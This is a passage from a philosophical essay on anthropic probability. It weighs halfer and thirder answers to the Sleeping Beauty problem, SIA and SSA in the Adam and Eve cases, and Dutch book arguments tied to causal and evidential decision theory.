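Adelstein admits that SIA justifies confidence about some chance events in the past. Suppose an otherwise finite universe became infinite only if players in a poker game a century ago were dealt many royal flushes. Someone who accepts SIA should think that the flushes were dealt. Adelstein compares this to believing that Caesar crossed the Rubicon because present evidence would otherwise be hard to explain. A halfer will deny that existing is the same kind of evidence as a historical record. But SIA doesn't justify any such confidence about Eve's card, even though it is already on top of the deck, because the extra people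 would all come after her and she knows that she is not one of them.

### A million wakings

Beauty's case needs only more wakings to look like Adam's. Bostrom supposes that tails brings a million further wakings after Monday's. A Lewisian halfer still gives heads 1/2 on waking, and divides the other half among 1,000,001 tails wakings. If someone then tells her that it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes

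(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,001) = 1,000,001 / 1,000,002.

The researchers can toss the coin that evening, so this reasoning makes Beauty almost certain how a fair coin will land before anyone has tossed it. The same reasoning gave Lewis's 2/3, a milder form of the result.

In another of Bostrom's cases, Beauty can be led to bet on this reasoning. The researchers will toss a coin ten times. Ten heads end the experiment, and any other result means a million days of waking and forgetting. On Monday, knowing the day, Beauty can take a bet that pays $1,000 if all ten tosses land heads and costs her $100,000 otherwise. The chance of ten heads is less than one in a thousand, but Bostrom calculates that a Lewisian halfer should put it at 99.8 per cent and value the bet at $798. Adelstein's version uses a poker game at the end of the first day. Beauty will wake infinitely many times unless the players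 deal ten royal flushes in a row, so when she learns that it is the first day, she becomes certain that they will. The example also works with a finite number of wakings, since the chance of that run is about 1 in 10⁵⁸ and 10⁷⁰ wakings would be plenty.

Lewis could repeat that "it is Monday" is inadmissible evidence. Bostrom offers the same defence for Quantum Joe, who is alone in the cosmos and has built a machine that will make 10,000 clones of him unless a quantum device shows zero, which has a one-in-ten chance of happening. Under SSA, Joe should be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it will show zero. Bostrom points out that objective chances summarise facts about the world but leave out anyone's place in it, so information about one's place can make credence differ from chance. This defence makes Joe and Beauty consistent, but it doesn't make it any more believable that Beauty can predict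 ten royal flushes from the date.

Thirders also end up with an extreme credence. With 1,000,002 possible wakings, Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes is 1/1,000,002, which Bostrom thinks is excessive for a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. But when she wakes, she doesn't know that the toss is still to come, and she thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the coin landed tails days ago. Once she learns that it is Monday, and therefore that the coin hasn't been tossed, her credence returns to 1/2. A Lewisian halfer departs from the known chance only after learning this.

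The thirder's position does allow a milder trick. Suppose Beauty buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance and arranges to be woken a million times if it wins and once if it loses. On each waking, she should think she has about a 50% chance of having won. This is the thirder's conflict with Reflection on a larger scale, and *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* counts such predictable shifts against SIA. But on Sunday, and again once the wakings are over, she has no reason to expect the money, so the arrangement only makes her more hopeful during the wakings.

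### Which halfers the cases reach

The Adam and Eve cases don't count against double halfers, although Adelstein heads his section on Beauty "Halfers are doomed!". A double halfer gives heads 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, however many wakings might follow, so she doesn't claim to predict coin flips or poker hands. *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, an essay written against Bentham's Bulldog, makes this point and says that only "single halfers", meaning Lewisian ones, think they can beat chance. Ackermans (2026) also argues against Lewisian halfers in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*. He argues from principles they accept that if Beauty has been dreaming, her credence in heads should fall below 1/2 when the researchers wake her.

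The double halfer has a different problem. Her credence in tails is 1/2, but she expects it to average more than that once someone announces the day. The average is 5/8 in the ordinary experiment and about 3/4 with a million extra wakings. The two-coin case raises a related problem for her.

The argument also depends on whether the same rule applies to people and wakings. Bostrom describes a variant in which tails creates a second person, whose Tuesday waking feels just like Beauty's Monday one, and he argues that Elga's reasoning should give 1/3 there as well. He notes that Kierland and Monton would resist this, because they treat duplicating a person differently from duplicating one person's wakings. If the two can be treated differently, someone can answer 1/2 for Beauty, weight worlds by how many people they contain, and tell Eve that her risk is 1/2. A thirder who follows Elga about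 wakings but SSA about people has to agree with the serpent. The Adam and Eve cases therefore don't divide halfers from thirders. The million-waking case is more direct because it involves only one woman.

SSA itself supports the halfer only if the reference class is narrow, as the example with eight outsiders showed. With M outside moments in the class, Beauty's credence in heads on waking in the ordinary experiment is

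(1/(M+1)) / (1/(M+1) + 2/(M+2)),

which tends to 1/3 as M grows. The Monday shift shrinks as well.

| Outside moments (M) | Heads on waking | Heads after "it is Monday" | Heads after "it is Monday", with a million extra tails wakings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.999999 |
| 8 | 0.357 | 0.526 | 0.99999 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| 1 billion | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

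With a billion outsiders in the reference class, a believer in SSA gives Elga's answers and can't predict the coin even when a million wakings depend on it. Adam's plan weakens for the same reason if the universe already holds a trillion other observers. But this defence works only while the outsiders outnumber the people or wakings that depend on the outcome. Adelstein's counterexample uses Graham's number, which is too large to write out with ordinary exponents. If that many future people will exist unless the next 100 hands of a poker game are all royal flushes, SSA favours the royal flushes, and the billions of people who have already lived are too few to change this.

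### Bostrom's way out

Bostrom thinks the Adam and Eve results come from using the universal reference class. He still thinks you should reason as if you were drawn from a class of observers, but he lets the class vary with what the observer knows at the time. Adam knows he is one of the first two humans, and his descendants will know they are not, so he can leave them out of his class. His early position is then no longer surprising. This avoids the serpent's conclusion without SIA, which Bostrom rejects because of the Presumptuous Philosopher.

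Bostrom's hybrid model applies the same idea to Beauty. Once someone tells her that it is Monday, she is at a new moment, distinct from H1, T1 and T2, at which she knows the day. There is one such moment after heads and one after tails. Beforehand she gave no credence to being at a moment of that kind, so her earlier credences include no probability of heads given that she is at one, and conditionalization does not determine her new credence in heads. Bostrom sets it at 1/2.

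But everyone who learns something goes from not knowing it to knowing it. Bostrom replies that this change usually makes no difference, but that Beauty's case is special. He treats it as special because doing so avoids both the Presumptuous Philosopher and the ten-toss bet. That reason will not persuade anyone who wanted to know why those results are wrong.

Under the model, Beauty's answer also depends on how often the researchers repeat the experiment. If they run it once, she gives heads 1/2 on waking. If they run it in two successive weeks and she can't tell which week it is, she gives 5/12 to heads on the current week's coin, and with thousands of runs the figure approaches 1/3. Bostrom regards this as a merit, because it matches the frequency of heads wakings over a long series. This dependence also means that a second experiment, with its own coin, changes what she should think about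 the current one.

In *The Extremely Simple Explanation of the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bentham's Bulldog objects to very narrow reference classes. If the class includes only people with exactly your evidence, he says, you should be nearly certain that you are a Boltzmann brain, a brain formed by random fluctuations with false memories. In a large enough universe, some such brain has every experience you could have, whichever theory of physics is true, so your observations are no longer evidence for one theory over another. A defender of flexible classes can use a wide class for physics and a narrow one for Adam and Beauty, but then needs a reason for the difference besides getting the desired answers.

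## The closed-eyes, two-coin and betting arguments

Double halfers don't claim to predict untossed coins, so the Adam and Eve cases are not an objection to their view. Bentham's Bulldog has other arguments that concern only Beauty, her memory and her money, and some of these count against double halfers too.

### Closed eyes

*The Closed Eyes Argument For Thirding* changes what happens after heads. The researchers wake Beauty in the laboratory on Monday, then put her in her own bed, erase her memory and wake her there on Tuesday. After tails, she still wakes in the laboratory on both days.

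She now wakes twice however the coin lands. Suppose she thinks about the coin before she opens her eyes. She could be in the laboratory after heads, at home after heads, or in the laboratory on either day after tails, and she gives each of these four possibilities 1/4. When she opens her eyes and sees the laboratory, she rules out being at home after heads, so her credence in heads becomes (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

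To apply this result to the original experiment, Bentham's Bulldog needs two more claims. The first, which few people would dispute, is that it makes no difference whether Beauty thought about the coin before looking. The second is that the added waking at home changes nothing. He points out that the researchers would presumably send her home after heads anyway, so he has added only the loss of memory.

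A Lewisian halfer can refuse that last claim by applying SSA to a reference class of all wakings that, for all Beauty knows with her eyes closed, might follow a memory wipe. In the new experiment, one of the two such wakings after heads is in the laboratory, and both are after tails. When Beauty sees the laboratory, heads therefore has weight 1/2 × 1/2 and tails has weight 1/2 × 2/2, which gives heads a probability of 1/3. In the original experiment, the only such waking after heads is in the laboratory, so heads stays at 1/2. The halfer can explain the difference by saying that in the new experiment Beauty might have opened her eyes at home, so seeing the laboratory gives her new evidence. But the halfer then has to accept that wiping Beauty's memory before a morning at home changes what Beauty should think in the laboratory, even once she can see that she isn't at home.

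A double halfer can agree that the home waking changes nothing and still stay at 1/2 when she sees the laboratory. But she would have gone to 1 on seeing her bedroom, so before looking, her credence in heads was 1/2 while her expected credence after looking was 5/8. She has the same problem with announcements of the day.

### Beauty's dreams

Ackermans reaches the same four centres without adding a waking. He supposes that early on both Monday and Tuesday, Beauty has a lucid dream, in which she knows she is dreaming. Her memories of Monday are gone by Tuesday, so she can't tell in the dream which day it is. She has these dreams whether the coin lands heads or tails, so they give her no reason to change her credence of 1/2 in heads. If the day and the coin are independent, and she thinks the two days equally likely, she gives each combination of day and coin result 1/4. When the researchers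 wake her, she can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

Ackermans can challenge Lewis's view with a weaker assumption than this. If the dreaming Beauty has a total credence of 1/2 in heads, and some of that goes to heads-and-Tuesday, then her credence x in heads-and-Monday is below 1/2. After she wakes, her credence in heads is x / (x + 1/2), which is also below 1/2. Lewis held that being woken is irrelevant to the coin, so he should accept the dreaming credence of 1/2. He also held that Beauty should conditionalize on learning the day, so he has little reason to deny that she should conditionalize on learning that the researchers are waking her today.

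Beauty could keep her credence in heads at 1/2 by moving all her credence in heads-and-Tuesday to heads-and-Monday. Ackermans uses another coin toss to show how strange that would be. In the example, you know that it is June but think every date equally likely. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads on any day except June 1, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later, you are still alive. Conditionalizing on your survival lowers your credence in heads to 1/31. The rule that keeps Beauty's credence at 1/2 would keep yours there too, by making you at least 1/2 confident that it is June 1.

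A halfer will find it harder to repeat the refusal from the closed-eyes case here, because neither Elga nor Lewis said that Beauty's sleep was dreamless. Even if it was, she can work out what she would have believed after a dream, and a dream contains no evidence about the coin. A halfer who still refuses has to say that rational belief depends on something besides evidence.

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. But he asks what plan she should make on Sunday for updating her beliefs, given that she may lose information and wants her beliefs to be accurate. Whatever credence she settles on, she will hold it once after heads and twice after tails. Schwarz averages the accuracy of the two tails wakings, so the heads waking gets a weight of 1/2, each tails waking gets 1/4, and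 the best credence in heads is 1/2. Adding the two tails scores instead would give all three wakings equal weight, and the best credence would be 1/3.

He prefers averaging because of a case about teleportation. While Fred sleeps, a machine will destroy his body and rebuild it on one moon if a coin lands heads, and on two moons if it lands tails. Adding the scores would have Fred wake up with credence 2/3 in tails. Some theories, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also imply that people constantly split, and adding would make anyone who took such a theory seriously grow ever more confident of it without new evidence. Averaging also gives halfers a principled answer to the closed-eyes argument. If Beauty wakes twice whether the coin lands heads or tails, she holds her belief the same number of times either way, which removes the difference that produced 1/2.

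Ackermans replies that Schwarz has changed the experiment. In Schwarz's version, the researchers erase Beauty's memory of Monday only after tails. In Lewis's version they erase it after heads too, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday, and her Sunday plan has to cover that waking as well. Averaging then gives heads 1/3. In Elga's version, where she also forgets Tuesday's waking, it gives 3/7. It would be odd if what Beauty should think on Monday depended on what she will remember on Wednesday. Ackermans gives a more extreme case in which tails brings a million wakings and Beauty learns the date at once on all but the first two. Averaging over all million gives those two wakings almost no weight, so on those days she should be 99.9998 per cent sure of heads.

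He then repairs the rule on Schwarz's behalf by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. This restores a credence in heads of 1/2 in every version, and 2/3 after she learns that it is Monday. But if Beauty cares about accuracy, she should also care how accurate she will be after learning the day, and when Ackermans counts both stages, her best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. That figure depends on weighting the stages equally and on one measure of accuracy, so this objection is weaker than the one about Wednesday's memories. Lewis defended 1/2 by arguing that Beauty had no new evidence, whereas Schwarz defends it while agreeing that her evidence favours tails.

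### Two coins

Ackermans does not refute double halfers, but refers readers to other problems with their view. Conitzer (2015) presents one of the worst in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*. Researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday, erasing her memory in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and she can't tell the coins apart. If she wakes and sees heads, how confident should she be that the two coins landed differently?

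The obvious answer is 1/2, but many double halfers use the Halfer Rule, which eliminates the possible worlds that the evidence excludes and rescales the rest in proportion. Seeing heads excludes only the world where both coins landed tails. The other three get 1/3 each, and the coins differ in two of them, so her credence that they differ is 2/3. The same reasoning gives 2/3 if she sees tails.

| Rule | Both heads | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads | Credence that the coins differ |
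| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halfer Rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| SIA | 1/4 × 2 | 1/4 × 1 | 1/4 × 1 | 1/2 |
| SSA, all of Beauty's wakings | 1/4 × 2/2 | 1/4 × 1/2 | 1/4 × 1/2 | 1/2 |

On Sunday Beauty knows that she will say 2/3 whatever she sees, yet she says 1/2. This is a worse conflict with Reflection than the thirder's. A thirder can point out that Beauty sometimes sleeps through Tuesday, but here she wakes on both days and says 2/3 on both. Conitzer adds that if someone then tells her the day, her answer under the Halfer Rule goes back to 1/2, since only two worlds remain. She knew this would happen too, and no drug affects her between the two answers.

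Lewis's view avoids this problem because, under SSA, Beauty's waking counts as a random draw from her two wakings, and she was twice as likely to draw a heads waking if both coins landed heads as if only one did. But the problem returns in Conitzer's variant, where the researchers save money by letting Beauty sleep through any day whose coin landed tails. Every waking is now a heads waking, so under SSA the three worlds with at least one heads get equal weight, and her credence that the coins differ rises to 2/3. Under SIA it stays at 1/2. The Lewisian halfer's answer on a heads day therefore depends on whether the researchers would have woken Beauty on a tails day, even though she could have told that day apart from this one. The halfer had to accept the same kind of dependence in the closed-eyes case.

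Bentham's Bulldog takes up Conitzer's example in "You Need Self-Locating Evidence!". He argues that anyone who ignores evidence about their place in the world can't count "today's coin landed heads" as evidence for two heads, and so must accept 2/3.

The blogger Ape in the Coat replies in *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence* that 2/3 is correct. He compares the case to the boy-or-girl puzzle. If you learn that at least one of a family's two children is a boy, the probability that the other is a girl is 2/3, but if you learn that the elder is a boy, it is 1/2. Similarly, Beauty first learns that at least one coin landed heads and then learns which. He also simulates bets and finds that if Beauty bets once in every run with a head, she breaks even on "both heads" at odds of two to one.

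The comparison fails because asking whether a family has at least one boy can lower the probability of a mixed pair, whereas nothing Beauty can see would lower her credence that the coins differ. If the answer is no, the probability of a mixed pair drops to zero, so the average over both answers is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/2. Beauty's situation is closer to meeting one of the two children at random, which leaves the probability of a mixed pair at 1/2. The simulation gets its result by settling bets only when Beauty sees heads. If the bookie settles one bet per run whichever face she sees, she breaks even on "the coins differ" at even odds.

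Ape in the Coat's deeper objection is that Beauty can't assign a probability to its being Monday, the radical claim from the discussion of the closed-eyes essay. He argues that in probability theory an event has to be true or false in each run of an experiment, and after tails "today is Monday" is neither. He would give "today is Monday" a probability of 1/2 if heads woke Beauty only on Monday and tails only on Tuesday, so he doesn't object to uncertainty about the date as such. In the actual experiment he allows only "a Monday waking happens in this run", which has probability 1.

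A reader of his essay answers that a bookie could walk in and offer Beauty a bet that it is Monday. The bet would have a definite winner, and she would need some idea of a fair price. Suppose the bookie charges 90 cents at each waking for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is Monday. If Beauty treats Monday as certain, she buys every ticket. She gains 10 cents if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails she gains 10 cents on Monday and loses 90 on Tuesday, so she loses an average of 35 cents a run. She would break even at about 67 cents, which matches the thirder's two-thirds credence that it is Monday.

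One can accept that Beauty needs betting odds and still deny that they measure a belief she ought to have. Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that no way of assigning purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, because such credences only encode practical goals. According to *Questioning Self-Location*, a short essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, someone who wants to maximise the winnings of all her duplicates should think herself equally likely to be any of them, while someone who cares only about the duplicates without red hair should divide her credence among those. This is a better defence than Ape in the Coat's, since it explains why the bookie's question has an answer. It has less force for Beauty than for duplicates, because all her winnings go to one person.

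### Two Dutch books

Ape in the Coat complained that Bentham's Bulldog claimed halfers could be led into a sure loss but never specified the bets. Bentham's Bulldog gives some in *Debating Cold Button Issues About Anthropics*, his notes to a debate with the blogger Cold Button Issues. Cold Button Issues thinks you should reason as if the present moment were drawn at random from all moments of conscious experience. This is SSA with the widest possible reference class, so his credence in heads is close to 1/3 if there are many other experiences in the world and 1/2 if Beauty's wakings are the only ones.

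How Beauty should bet depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. If the coin lands tails, she faces the same offer twice in the same state of mind, so she can expect to choose the same way both times. A causal decision theorist counts only the one payoff her present choice causes. An evidential decision theorist counts the tails payoff twice, because her present choice is evidence that she chooses the same way at the other awakening.

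Bentham's Bulldog gives a Dutch book for each way of betting. The bookie repeats the waking bet at every waking. All amounts are in cents.

| Whom it catches | Sunday bet | Bet at each waking | Total after heads | Total after tails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thirder credences, choices linked | heads +90, tails −80 | heads −100, tails +30 | 90 − 100 = −10 | −80 + 30 + 30 = −20 |
| Halfer credences, choices not linked | heads −60, tails +70 | heads +50, tails −40 | −60 + 50 = −10 | 70 − 40 − 40 = −10 |

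The sums are right. Either Sunday bet looks worth taking, with an expected gain of 5 cents at a credence of 1/2. What Beauty expects from the waking bets depends on both her credence and her decision theory:

| Beauty | Heads −100, tails +30 | Heads +50, tails −40 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thirder, causal | −13.3 | −10 |
| Thirder, evidential | +6.7 | −36.7 |
| Halfer, causal | −35 | +5 |
| Halfer, evidential | −20 | −15 |

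The causal thirder and the evidential halfer refuse both waking bets and so avoid a guaranteed loss. The causal halfer and the evidential thirder each accept one of the bets and lose money however the coin lands.

With suitable stakes, a bookie can exploit a causal bettor at any credence in heads above 1/3 and an evidential bettor at any credence below 1/2. Cold Button Issues can't stay safe under either theory, because his credence changes with the number of other observers. A bookie can exploit him in a crowded world if he treats his choices as linked, and in an empty world if he doesn't. He is worse off in between, where a credence of 5/14, for example, can be exploited under both theories. In a world like ours, there are so many other observers that his credence is barely above 1/3, so if he bets causally, the bookie has almost no margin to exploit.

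Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, proved the general result behind the table. Causal thirders and evidential followers of the Halfer Rule accept exactly the same bets, and neither is vulnerable to a Dutch book. The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at wakings she can't tell apart, that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin, and that the bet has no effects beyond its stated payoff. The bookie must also not deceive her. If he came only on Mondays, she could infer the day from his arrival. Briggs adopts Christopher Hitchcock's solution, in which the bookie sleeps and wakes on the same schedule as Beauty. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

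The Dutch book against halfers gives no support to 1/3 unless one already accepts causal decision theory, which is disputed. It does narrow the halfer's options, because evidential decision theory protects only the double halfer. Kai Draper and Joel Pust found a Dutch book against Lewis's view that Beauty's credence in heads should be 2/3 once she learns it is Monday. It uses one bet on Sunday and another after she learns the day. By then she can't confuse this waking with another, so linking her choices across wakings, as evidential decision theory does, doesn't help her. A halfer who wants to avoid Dutch books therefore has to give up Lewis's 2/3, and if she adopts the Halfer Rule instead, she faces Conitzer's two-coin argument.

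Causal thirders can also be led into a sure loss. Schwarz describes a Sunday bet that pays $8 on heads and costs $7 on tails. At each waking Beauty may then say "deal". After heads this costs her $9. After tails it earns her a single payment of $6, and only if she says it on both days. A causal thirder who is at least 75 per cent confident that she would also say it at the other tails waking should say it now, and she then loses $1 however the coin lands. This doesn't contradict Briggs, whose bets never depend on what Beauty does on another day. But it means that betting causally protects a thirder only against bets that pay separately at each waking.

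Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, tries to avoid the choice between decision theories by giving Beauty a different goal. She bets fractions of her wealth and wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. At even odds, her best plan is to bet nothing on Sunday and a third of her wealth on tails at each waking, which is what the standard formula for such bets gives for a credence of 2/3 in tails. Abramowitz shows that a thirder who bets this way is immune to Dutch books and a halfer isn't. But his halfer judges each waking bet on its own. If she counted the tails bet twice, as an evidential decision theorist would, she would accept exactly the bets that his thirder accepts, so the result still depends on the choice between decision theories.

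Briggs also gives a reason unrelated to betting for preferring the thirder's rule. Adding irrelevant detail to a description of Beauty's situation shouldn't change her credence in heads, and it doesn't under the thirder's rule, but it can change her credence a great deal under the Halfer Rule. If her two tails wakings differ in some trivial way, such as how the fly in Neal's example moves, the Halfer Rule gives heads about 1/3, as Neal's method does.
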